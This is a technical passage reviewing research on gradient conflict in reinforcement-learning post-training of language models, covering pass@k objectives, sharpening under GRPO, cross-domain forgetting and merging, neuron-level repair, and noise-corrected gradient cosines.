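To test whether hard problems have negative agreement scores, Barakat and colleagues took 2,000 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset and sampled 32 responses to each from two reasoning models. They kept only the easiest and hardest problems and computed gradients only for the final hidden layer.

| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
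|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 86 (success below 10%) | 29 (success below 5%) |
| Easy problems (success above 85%) | 464 | 627 |
| Mean agreement score, equal weights | +0.0028 | +0.030 |
| Mean agreement score, pass@k weights | −0.0011 | −0.27 |

In both models, the hard problems had mostly negative scores and the easy ones mostly positive scores, so weighting by pass@k reversed the sign of the average. The sign also reversed for the Llama model at every other cutoff tested.

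The selection of problems limits how far these results apply to ordinary training. For the Llama model, the filter removed 1,450 of the 2,000 problems, all of intermediate difficulty. The success rate usually has its largest gradient on such problems, and including them would change the average gradient that defines every agreement score. The final layer may also behave differently from the rest of the network.

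Each hard problem's gradient is estimated from very little data. Barakat and colleagues report weights of roughly 12, 4 and 1 for the hard problems, which match k = 32 and one, two or three correct responses out of 32. Problems with a single correct response carry more than three quarters of the total weight in the Llama measurement. In the Qwen measurement, a success rate below 5% allows at most one correct response per problem. But random error from such small samples would push scores in both directions, so it does not easily explain why the hard problems' scores cluster below zero.

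A systematic error could explain the cluster. Barakat and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes the responses more typical than samples from the model's full distribution. If the gradients are computed for the full distribution, even a problem the model always solves contributes a gradient towards still more typical responses. The gradient from a rare correct response to a hard problem would tend to point the other way.

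Gradients conflicted less often on programming problems. The inner product was negative for 5.6% of pairs among 164 problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, and for 23.3% of pairs among 60 problems with Llama-3.1-8B. Unrelated gradients would give about 50%. The most negative product for the coding model came from two problems that it solved in every sample. A success rate of exactly 1 is the maximum, so its true gradient is zero, and the negative product probably reflects estimation error.

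### Training a model for pass@8

A later experiment by Barakat and colleagues avoids the filtering and the restriction to one layer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximize pass@8 in five 500-step runs, each on a different random sample of 2,000 problems. At five checkpoints, they sampled 32 responses to each of 500 held-out problems and computed gradients for all trainable parameters.

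| Step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cosine of the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 percentage points over the whole run and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.49. The cosine was slightly positive at the start and negative at every later checkpoint, which is necessary under the identity for pass@1 to keep falling.

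Sampling noise is unlikely to have produced the negative cosines. Both gradients were estimated from the same 32 responses, so the two estimates share much of their error, and shared error tends to make an inner product more positive. The true conflict may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

The experiment has no comparison run trained for pass@1, which would show whether the pass@8 weights caused the fall. A problem with a success rate of 70% has a pass@8 weight of only 0.002, so training does almost nothing to maintain that rate, and noisy updates could gradually lower it even without systematic conflict. The negative cosines favor conflict over this explanation, but less directly than a matched pass@1 run could. The result also comes from one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

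### Falling coverage in GRPO training

Ordinary GRPO training often does the opposite, raising pass@1 but lowering pass@k at high k. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps on about 40,000 problems, using 64 problems per step and eight responses to each. Averaged over four test benchmarks, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling. They found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

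Nguyen and colleagues measured the effects of updates because comparing gradients across so many problems would have taken too much computation. They had the base model write four responses to each training problem, then recorded how much an update changed the log-probability of the responses to problems outside the batch. They measured interference by the average change for correct responses, and its strength by the mean squared change for all responses. During training, the average change became more negative and the mean squared change grew. They interpret this growth as a sign that the gradients of different problems were becoming more alike.

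Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. Pass@128 tended to fall more between two checkpoints when correct solutions to test problems lost more log-probability. They conclude that interference is a key cause of the falling coverage.

Their measure can become negative without any loss of ability, however. Let q be the base model's distribution over the correct responses to a problem. Under the trained policy, the average log-probability of those responses is

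E_q[ log π(y|x) ] = log p(x) − KL( q ‖ π restricted to correct responses ) − constant.

The first term depends on the success rate, and the second on how the policy divides its probability among the correct responses. Suppose the base model gives a problem's one wrong response a probability of 0.70 and its two correct responses 0.20 and 0.10, and training changes these probabilities to 0.009, 0.990 and 0.001. The success rate rises from 30% to 99%, but the average log-probability of the base model's correct responses falls from −1.84 to −2.31. By the measure of Nguyen and colleagues, this would be negative interference.

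The second term could be large on real mathematics problems, because each can have an enormous number of correct solutions that differ only in wording. The correlation with pass@128 suggests that success rates also fell on some problems, but it doesn't show that conflicting gradients were the reason, since both quantities could simply fall as training goes on.

### Sharpening as another explanation

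Much of the other evidence from these runs fits sharpening, in which a policy concentrates on the responses that were already most likely. As training progressed, the policy's responses became more probable under the base model. The base model's own samples became less probable under the policy, whether or not they were correct. The policy usually improved on problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model, and usually got worse on problems whose correct solutions were unlikely.

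Nguyen and colleagues show that a policy gradient can produce sharpening even with a single prompt. Their model chooses among 50 answers, two of which are correct. When one correct answer started out more likely than the other, ten steps of supervised training made the two equally likely, while policy-gradient training widened the gap.

Shifting probability from one correct response to another does not lower pass@k, which depends only on the total probability of all correct responses. For pass@256 to fall, the policy must become less likely to solve some problems. The reward in these runs could cause this even for a problem trained alone. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the required box earned −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer earned −1. A group of eight wrong responses could therefore still cause an update that made boxed wrong answers more probable.

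The reported declines, however, are spillover from training onto test problems, which can happen without the training problems conflicting with one another. Training on each problem might strengthen the same tendency to favor likely responses, in which case the problems' gradients would point in similar directions.

General sharpening of the model's output distribution can produce the same pattern as the GRPO runs, with higher average pass@1 and lower average pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one test problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and that each problem has only one wrong answer. If we cube the answer probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, which is equivalent to sampling at a third of the temperature, the success rates become 77% and 0.015%. Average pass@1 rises from 32.5% to 38.6%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 52%.

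The style of the solutions gives better evidence that training on some problems affects others. The Qwen2.5-Math models write Python code for some problems and ordinary language for others. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, one of the four benchmarks. During training the model almost entirely stopped writing code, including on Minerva. The preference for ordinary language, which helped on most training problems, had spread to problems where code worked better. On Minerva overall, pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

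Several experiments could separate sharpening from conflict:

- Train on individual problems alone, with as many responses to each as in the joint run. If a problem's success rate falls below its base rate even then, other problems are not needed to explain the fall.
- Split the change in log-probability into the two terms above, to see how much of it comes from lower success rates.
- Lower the base model's sampling temperature until its responses are as uniform as the trained policy's. If pass@256 falls just as far, general sharpening is a sufficient explanation.

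Sampling the trained policy at a higher temperature would also help show whether it might still produce some of the missing solutions. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated all models at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which removes more of the rare solutions from a sharpened policy than from the base model.

### Clipping, the KL penalty and SELF

Clipping is one of two features of GRPO that should keep the policy from changing too much. It removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability further once that probability has moved more than 20% from its value under the policy that generated the response. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far probability changes exceeded this limit. The excess stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the base model's responses to training problems. This is direct evidence that clipping does not limit changes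 outside the batch, where the algorithm does not apply it.

Their case against the usual KL penalty is theoretical, because their GRPO runs did not use one. The reverse KL penalizes dropped responses only lightly. If a policy drops a correct response with a base probability of 1% and rescales the rest, the divergence is only 0.01 nats, which reduces the objective by 0.0004 at β = 0.04. The penalty therefore does little to stop updates from other problems from eliminating a rare solution. It would not itself eliminate the solution, since every correct response is more probable under the tilted target than under the base model.

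Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, a method that trains only on problems where the model's greedy response, produced by always choosing the most likely token, is wrong. It also adds a small forward KL penalty, which discourages the policy from forgetting any of the base model's responses. The table shows percentages averaged over the four benchmarks. High k is the largest number of attempts reported for each benchmark.

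| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@k, high k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base model | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| | GRPO | 30.1 | 73.0 |
| | SELF | 29.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 23.8 | 78.1 |
| | GRPO | 38.0 | 74.2 |
| | SELF | 37.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Base model | 9.7 | 60.6 |
| | GRPO | 20.5 | 53.4 |
| | SELF | 20.8 | 63.0 |

SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and it lost little or no pass@1. Its coverage was below the base model's in three combinations, compared with ten for GRPO. Results differed widely between benchmarks, which can't be seen from the averages. Most of the Llama model's loss under GRPO came from AIME 2025, where coverage dropped from 48.2% to 25.3%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the drop is about seven problems.

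The results make SELF a promising way to preserve coverage, but they don't establish why it works, because Nguyen and colleagues made two changes at once. They left out easy problems, which should help if those problems interfere with hard ones, and they used a forward KL penalty, which should help if sharpening causes the loss of coverage, since it protects the base model's less likely responses. Runs with only one of the changes would show which matters more, although even a benefit from leaving out easy problems could come from less sharpening.

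### Problems that stay unsolved

If easy problems hold back hard ones, the hard ones should improve when the easy ones are absent. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found a group of hard problems that did not. They studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, and called a problem unlearnable if, in each of three independent runs, the model produced at least one correct response during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end.

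Qwen2.5-0.5B learned 26% of the hard problems, and another 30% were unlearnable. For a further 24%, the model never produced a correct response in at least one of the runs. The rest changed category between runs. For Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on a larger set, 17% were unlearnable and 14% were learned.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the unlearnable problems had too few correct responses. They fixed every group at one correct response and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct responses when necessary. The model still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly, but not on the unlearnable ones. Loosening the clipping or removing the KL penalty did not help either. Even when they trained only on the unlearnable problems, with 64 responses to each, the average reward barely rose. Interference from easier problems could not have caused that failure, although the unlearnable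 problems might still have interfered with one another.

Chen and colleagues tested for interference directly by comparing the gradients of correct and incorrect responses. For all hard problems, the gradients of correct and incorrect responses to the same problem were similar at first. As training progressed, they came to oppose each other on the learnable problems but stayed aligned on the unlearnable ones. The researchers also compared the gradients of correct responses from each group with those of incorrect responses from the whole training set, and found no clear difference between the two groups. They conclude that there is little gradient interference between responses.

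The meaning of the within-problem result depends on whether the gradients include the advantages, which are positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. If they do, aligned gradients mean that the two updates support each other. If they are gradients of log-probability alone, penalizing a wrong response with an aligned gradient also makes the correct one less probable, and the unlearnable problems would then be the ones where interference persisted. Chen and colleagues treat a negative cosine as interference, which fits gradients that include the advantages. The comparison across problems is less sensitive to this choice, because the learnable and unlearnable groups looked alike.

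*ResRL* does not share this conclusion: *ResRL* (2026) links weak gains in the probability of correct responses to interference from the gradients of incorrect ones. The analysis covers the network's output layer, which multiplies an internal representation h by a matrix to get a score for each token. If δ is the gradient with respect to those scores, the inner product of two output-layer gradients is exactly

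⟨ δ⁻, δ⁺ ⟩ ⟨ h⁻, h⁺ ⟩,

where the minus and plus signs mark an incorrect and a correct response. Two responses with similar representations can therefore interfere strongly, and responses with perpendicular representations cannot interfere in this layer at all. The two findings are compatible if such interference slows learning on many problems but doesn't determine which ones remain unlearnable.

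The unlearnable problems stood out because their gradients had little similarity to those of other problems. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of 100 problems per group and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. For the smaller Qwen model, the gradients of easy problems had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarities with all groups, including their own. Low similarity means that progress on other problems transfers poorly to the unlearnable ones, not that it makes performance on them worse.

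Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to write problems similar to the unlearnable ones, some of which differed from an original only in their numbers. Training on these new problems, or on simpler parts of the original ones, brought little improvement on the originals. In two examples, the cosine between the original and the new problems was only 0.30 and 0.37. Many correct responses to unlearnable problems also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so rewarding them may have taught the model nothing useful.

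The high cosines among easy problems come only from correct responses, whereas GRPO also uses incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues show, under an added assumption about how the gradients are composed, that GRPO's zero-sum advantages cancel any direction that all the responses share, while supervised training keeps it. Averaging only correct responses resembles supervised training, so part of the similarity may come from features such as formatting that would cancel in a full GRPO update.

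Training on unlearnable problems may, in turn, harm performance on others. When training continued for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose while validation accuracy dropped, possibly because the model memorized those problems. If so, training harder on problems with unusual gradients could cause the interference that Chen and colleagues did not find in their comparison.

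### Different wordings of the same prompt

Gradients can differ even when only the wording of a task changes. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) measured this during supervised training on many tasks, using several instruction templates for the same examples. The gradients for different templates had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.54. The gradients for at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and on 64% of the trained parameters in one with 8 billion.

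Gradients can have opposite signs on most parameters and still largely agree. For example, if the entries of four gradients were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, at least two of the four would differ in sign on 60% of the parameters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that the cosines between the templates' gradients were consistently positive, so a small step for one template would also help the others. These gradients do not conflict under the definition based on inner products.

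Sadrieh and Štefánik nevertheless attribute their weaker results with batches containing all the templates for an example to interference. Across four models, the average score for overlap with the reference answers differed by at most 0.01 between these mixed batches and single-template batches, and each method was ahead on two models. On the worst template for each task, mixed batches scored higher on three of the four models. These were supervised runs, so the gradients kept any direction shared by all the responses, and the cosines could be considerably lower under GRPO.

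## Measurements across domains: nearly orthogonal gradients and lost skills

If GRPO's zero-sum advantages cancel whatever all the responses share, gradients from different domains should overlap less in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Zhu and colleagues used each method to train separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. They then computed the cosine between the total weight changes for each pair of domains. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cosines averaged about 0.00001. Under supervised training, their absolute values were between about 0.1 and 1, and some were negative.

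Reinforcement learning also changed the weights far less than supervised training did. The total change had a length of about 0.03, compared with 7.4 for supervised training. Only about 20% of the parameters moved by more than 0.00001, compared with 93%.

Gradient conflict compares two gradients at the same parameters, so a cosine between the weight changes from two finished runs does not measure it. That cosine is also a poor guide to transfer. Training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy by 7.6 points, even though the weight changes for mathematics and science were about as unrelated as two random directions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in magnitude with 1.5 billion parameters.

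### How zero-sum advantages cancel a shared direction

Zhu and colleagues explain the low overlap with a lemma about a single GRPO step. Let Sₖ be the gradient of the log-probability of response k, let S̄ be the mean of these gradients over the G responses to the prompt, and let dₖ = Sₖ − S̄ be the residual, the part in which response k differs from the mean. The prompt gradient is then

g(x) = (1/G) Σ Aₖ Sₖ = (1/G) S̄ Σ Aₖ + (1/G) Σ Aₖ dₖ.

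The advantages sum to zero, so the term with S̄ vanishes. The inner product with the gradient of a prompt x′ from another domain therefore depends only on the residuals:

⟨ g(x), g(x′) ⟩ = (1/G²) Σₖ Σₗ Aₖ A′ₗ ⟨ dₖ, d′ₗ ⟩.

Suppose a science prompt has a correct response with gradient (10, 1, 0) and an incorrect one with gradient (10, −1, 0). For a code prompt, the corresponding gradients are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). In supervised training on the two correct responses, the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In GRPO, the correct and incorrect responses have advantages of +1 and −1, so the shared 10 cancels. Averaged over each prompt's two responses, the gradients become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

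The lemma does not guarantee this outcome. If the code prompt's correct response had the gradient (10, −1, 0) and its incorrect one (10, 1, 0), the cosine would be 0.98 in supervised training and −1 in GRPO. Zhu and colleagues argue that residuals from different domains are independent, and that independent vectors in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Independent sampling makes the random errors independent, but the average gradients of two domains can still point the same way or opposite ways, because both pass through the same network. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues accept that the residuals of some domains may be coupled.

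How much the cancellation matters also depends on how the model samples its responses. If they come from the policy's full distribution, S̄ is zero on average, so subtracting it removes only noise, as any baseline does. But Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which can bias S̄ towards more typical responses. The response gradients had a length of about 0.1 and the residuals about 0.01, so S̄ made up most of the response gradients. Even so, the response gradients of different domains had cosines of only about 0.001 before any cancellation, compared with about 0.1 in supervised training. Sampling from the policy instead of copying outside responses may therefore explain more of this difference than the advantages do.

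The lemma implies an upper limit on interference. If the residuals in domain i have an average squared length of at most Vᵢ², the expected inner product between the gradients of domains i and j is at most VᵢVⱼ in absolute value. In supervised training, the corresponding limit depends on the full length of the response gradients, which was about 7. However, Vᵢ² also limits the squared length of domain i's own gradient, so a small V reduces both the benefit and the harm of a step. Adam's rescaling can undo both reductions.

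### Mixed, staged and merged training

The accuracy results are more direct evidence that the domains can coexist in one model. Zhu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters either on a mixture of the four domains or on one domain at a time, in the order mathematics, science, code, logic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
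| None (base model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, staged | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, staged | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Staged reinforcement learning gave the best result in every domain, while staged supervised training left performance in all four domains below the base model's. Most of the supervised collapse came from logic, but logic was the last stage, so no later training could have erased what the model learned there. Supervised training on logic alone had raised logic accuracy to 35%. The earlier stages seem to have left the model unable to learn logic from the same kind of data, which is different from forgetting it.

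If the weight changes for different domains do not interact, one can also add them together. In the method that Zhu and colleagues call Parallel-RL, each domain trains its own copy of the base model, and the merged model is

W = W(base) + ΔW(mathematics) + ΔW(science) + ΔW(logic) + ΔW(code).

They tested it by training all of the model's weights. The table shows the average gain over the base model in percentage points on six benchmarks.

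| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each domain | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Mixed training | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Staged training | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Sum of weight changes | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Sum after removing small and opposing changes | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Sum, then brief mixed training | 10.7 | 8.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the plain sum retained about 95% of the separate models' performance, but this figure includes accuracy the base model already had. The sum kept 71% of the improvement from training in the smaller model and about half in the larger one. The brief mixed training, on a sample 5% the size of the original training set, then raised performance above that of the separate models. Summing weight changes from supervised training instead left both models performing far below the base model.

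Results from the 7-billion-parameter model are further evidence that the changes interact. When Zhu and colleagues left one domain's changes out of the sum, accuracy on that domain fell below the base model's in all four cases, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Each drop is within or close to the measurement error, but their consistency suggests that combining the other three domains' changes slightly reduced accuracy on the omitted one.

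Logic games such as Sudoku and mazes interfere more clearly with other domains. When a model trained on these games was merged with the mathematics model, the result scored 4.0 points lower on mathematics and 6.0 points lower on games than the separate models. Merging the game model with the code model lowered scores by 3.3 points on code and 4.9 on games. In a two-dimensional projection, the response gradients for games overlapped with those for mathematics and code, whereas the original four domains formed separate clusters. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such plots to decide which domains to train in parallel, but the games result is a single counterexample and therefore little evidence for the rule.

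### Losing mathematics with a cosine near zero

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, also found nearly perpendicular gradients, but later training stages substantially reduced their model's performance in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking using GRPO with no KL penalty, first on code, then on mathematics, question answering and creative writing. They continued each stage until performance in that domain stopped improving. After the last stage, they trained on mathematics again.

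| Latest stage | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| Mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 |

Training on question answering caused most of the loss, lowering the mathematics score by 6.6 points. Yet training the base model on question answering alone had raised that score from 43.2 to 55.3. Question answering can therefore help or harm mathematics depending on the starting point, so no fixed measure of similarity between the two domains could predict both results.

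The training order also mattered. When question answering came first and mathematics second, the mathematics score reached 65.3 and the question answering score fell only from 63.3 to 63.0. The cosine between two gradients at a single point is symmetric, so it cannot be used to determine which order is harmful.

Ding and colleagues measured gradients during a separate run that mixed all four domains. The cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed near zero throughout. Some layers had consistently negative cosines and others consistently positive ones, but these were also small. The mixed run ended with a mathematics score of 64.8, only 2.0 points below training on mathematics alone, so the gradients in the staged run may have been different.

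### Shared neurons with different edits

To locate the damage, Ding and colleagues compared the neurons each domain changes with the neurons it uses. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. For each domain and layer, they selected the 10% of neurons whose weights had changed most in single-domain training and, separately, the 10% with the strongest average activation. They measured the overlap between two domains' sets as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

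For the most changed neurons, this overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, so any two domains shared at most about a third of them. Mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515 in their active neurons, so they shared about two thirds of them. Creative writing had the most distinct active neurons, with overlaps of 0.26 to 0.30. Training on one domain can therefore change neurons that another domain relies on, even if training on that other domain hardly changes them.

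On neurons that training on code and training on mathematics had both changed strongly, the two sets of edits had a positive average cosine at every depth, which fits the large benefit of code training for mathematics. For mathematics and question answering, the average was negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21. Such local differences can cancel in a single cosine computed over all the weights.

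### Damage from curvature

A near-zero inner product also fails to rule out damage because it describes only the first-order effect of a step. Let L be the loss on mathematics, θ the parameters after the mathematics stage, and δ the total change during later training. Ding and colleagues use the exact expansion

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = ⟨ ∇L(θ), δ ⟩ + ½ δᵀ H̄ δ.

H̄ is a weighted average of the matrix of second derivatives along the straight line from θ to θ + δ. The first term is the first-order effect, and the second depends on curvature.

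If the mathematics stage has converged, ∇L(θ) is almost zero, and so is its inner product with any later change in θ. Later training can still harm the earlier skill, as the one-logit model shows. With β = 1, training on prompt B alone takes the logit to 1, where B's gradient is zero. Training on prompt A then lowers the logit. At first this has no first-order effect on B, but by the time the logit reaches 0, B's objective has fallen by 0.12.

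Weight changes of the same length can do very different amounts of damage, depending on their direction. In the two-parameter model, the curvature along the first parameter is 100 times that along the second. Starting from the solution that reaches both targets, a short move along the first parameter therefore raises the loss 100 times as much as an equally long move along the second. Even a small weight change can do substantial damage if the curvature in its direction is high. If the curvature stays constant, doubling the length of a change quadruples the second term but only doubles the first.

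Ding and colleagues tested whether training on question answering had moved the weights in a sensitive direction. They estimated the curvature of the mathematics objective along the part of the weight change that they suspected of causing the damage, by comparing gradients a short distance to either side. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature was 4.5 times that of a random direction with the same number of units in each layer. The ratio was 1.3 halfway through the question-answering stage, and the curvature was negative at the end.

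The initial result supports the idea of a sensitive direction, but the later ones show that curvature at one point does not describe the whole path. Ding and colleagues did not measure the path average H̄ or the first-order term, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from curvature.

### Rolling back changes and retraining

A stronger test was to undo part of the question-answering update without further training. Ding and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying three quantities:

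- how active it was in both mathematics and question answering,
- how much question answering had changed it,
- how strongly that change opposed the earlier mathematics change.

They then restored the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage. Restoring 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics performance, while restoring a random 1.3% made mathematics performance slightly worse. When they included attention units and raised the share restored to 9.8%, they recovered 57.4% of the loss, and the mathematics score rose from 59.9 to 63.7. Question answering lost only 0.13 of the 1.8 points it had gained in that stage. This is good evidence that much of the change that harmed mathematics was separable from the change that improved question answering.

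The evidence that opposing edits caused the harm is weaker. When Ding and colleagues restored the same number of neurons in each layer but ranked them only by shared activity, the recovery was again 20.4%. Ranking them only by opposition recovered 12.7%. The opposition score had helped determine how many neurons to restore in each layer, so it may still have mattered there. These comparisons involve differences of about half a point in single runs, too small to identify the best rule.

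Retraining on mathematics after the final stage raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0 and changed the other scores little. Ding and colleagues call this a short refresher and show that gradient descent can quickly undo a change along a direction with strong positive curvature. But the selected checkpoint came after 135 steps, compared with 180 steps in the original mathematics stage, which started from a similar score of 59.6 after code training. Most of the recovery came early in the refresher, but the final scores don't establish that the model recovered a hidden skill faster than it would have learned it anew.

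In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score only from 48.1 to 47.6, and 45 more training steps on mathematics raised it to 48.8. The direction matches the main experiment, but the drop is small enough to be noise.

### Updates that reverse one another

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how consecutive updates change the probabilities of individual tokens. The change in a token's log-probability depends on the parameter step and on how strongly each parameter affects that token. Two steps can therefore be perpendicular in parameter space and still have opposing effects on the output.

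For example, in the two-parameter model, a first step of (0.1, 1) raises the logit on prompt B by 0.2 and leaves the logit on A unchanged. A second step of (−1, 0.1) is exactly perpendicular to the first, but lowers B's logit by 0.99 and A's by 1.01. The cosine between the two steps' effects on the logits is −0.70. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that for small steps u and v, the average product of their effects on N token log-probabilities is approximately uᵀFv. Here F is the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of the tokens' log-probability gradients.

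In each of the main experiment's 32 repetitions, Qwen3-4B received one update on two mathematics prompts and then one on two chat prompts, with four responses to each prompt. Each repetition used different prompts and responses. The updates changed only the last layer block and the output layer. Damage was defined as how much the chat update lowered the average log-probability of responses to other mathematics prompts.

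To measure reversal, Lin and colleagues used a third set of mathematics prompts. For every token whose log-probability fell in the first update and rose in the second, they multiplied the fall by the rise, then averaged over all tokens. Across the 32 repetitions, this backtracking score had a rank correlation of 0.40 with damage (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69). The correlation was −0.19 for a score based on the cosine of the two gradients at the starting point, and −0.22 for a version that added up conflict separately in different parts of the network.

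This evidence against gradient measures is weaker than it appears. For a single step with a learning rate of one millionth, the first-order expansion should predict most of the damage. That expansion uses the inner product of the actual chat step with the gradient on the responses used to measure damage. Lin and colleagues instead used the gradient from the two mathematics prompts in the first update, which may be a poor substitute. Their cosine score also counts every positive cosine as zero, so it cannot distinguish weak agreement from strong.

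The meaning of the damage score is also uncertain. The score uses sampled responses whether or not they are correct, so a fall in their probability does not necessarily lower accuracy. If all four responses to a mathematics prompt received the same reward, the experiment gave them equal positive weight, whereas GRPO would have given them an advantage of zero. When all four were wrong, the update could therefore make wrong responses more probable.

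Lin and colleagues built a training method, OSOL, on the idea of backtracking. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one domain as the focus and give it more weight than the others.
2. Compute how the previous update changed the log-probability of each response token in that domain.
3. For tokens that became less probable, subtract a small amount from the advantage, with larger amounts for larger falls. The standard deviation of the correction is 3% of that of the weighted advantages.
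4. Take an ordinary clipped GRPO step with the corrected advantages.

The correction makes the new update less likely to immediately restore tokens that the previous update suppressed. The test used four equally represented domains and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Chat | Average |
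|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 69.0 | 43.0 |
| Module-level gradient surgery | 57.6 | 38.6 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 45.6 |
| OSOL | 58.2 | 45.3 | 19.3 | 70.0 | 48.2 |

Code accounts for over 90% of OSOL's advantage over GRPO. Ordinary GRPO left the code score 7 points below the base model's, even though code made up a quarter of the training examples. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the drop.

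On an 8-billion-parameter base model, OSOL averaged 37.4, GRPO with a weak KL penalty averaged 37.0, and plain GRPO averaged 35.1. Choosing a focus domain without correcting any tokens gave 36.0, so the correction itself added about 1.4 points. When Lin and colleagues spread corrections of the same overall size randomly across tokens, the average fell to 18.4, below the untrained model's 22.4. This sensitivity to a small correction may mean that some runs were unstable, which would make the smaller differences hard to interpret.

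Backtracking is also hard to predict before it happens. Among tokens that had become less probable, the size of the drop predicted which ones would rebound only slightly better than chance (area under the curve 0.567, where 0.5 is chance). A curvature estimate scored 0.498. If OSOL's gain is reproducible, it may therefore come from something broader than preventing specific reversals.

### Why noise makes cosines look small

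Noise can hide conflict between single prompts, and it can likewise produce a near-zero cosine between two domains with identical gradients. Suppose the measured gradient of each domain is the true gradient g plus an independent random error n with mean zero, and let ρ be the noise energy divided by the signal energy, E|n|²/|g|². The errors cancel on average in the inner product between domains, but they multiply each gradient's expected squared length by 1 + ρ. If both domains have the same ρ, and the measured lengths are close to their expected values, then

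measured cosine ≈ true cosine / (1 + ρ).

With a ρ of 99, two identical gradients have a measured cosine of about 0.01, and two opposite ones about −0.01. The noise energy is inversely proportional to the number of independently sampled prompts, so a batch 99 times as large would reduce ρ to 1 and raise the cosine for identical gradients to 0.5.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, describe a way to remove this bias from squared lengths. They split a batch into two halves, compute a gradient from each, and take the inner product of the two. The halves have independent errors, so the expected result is |g|². The same idea gives a corrected cosine:

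corrected cosine = ⟨ g₁, g₂ ⟩ / √( ⟨ g₁ᵃ, g₁ᵇ ⟩ ⟨ g₂ᵃ, g₂ᵇ ⟩ ),

where a and b mark the halves of each domain's batch. The estimate is still unreliable when the batches are small, because the denominator may be close to zero or even negative. A simpler check is to compute the cosine between two halves of the same domain's batch. If that is also close to zero, a near-zero cosine between domains is no evidence that their true gradients are perpendicular.

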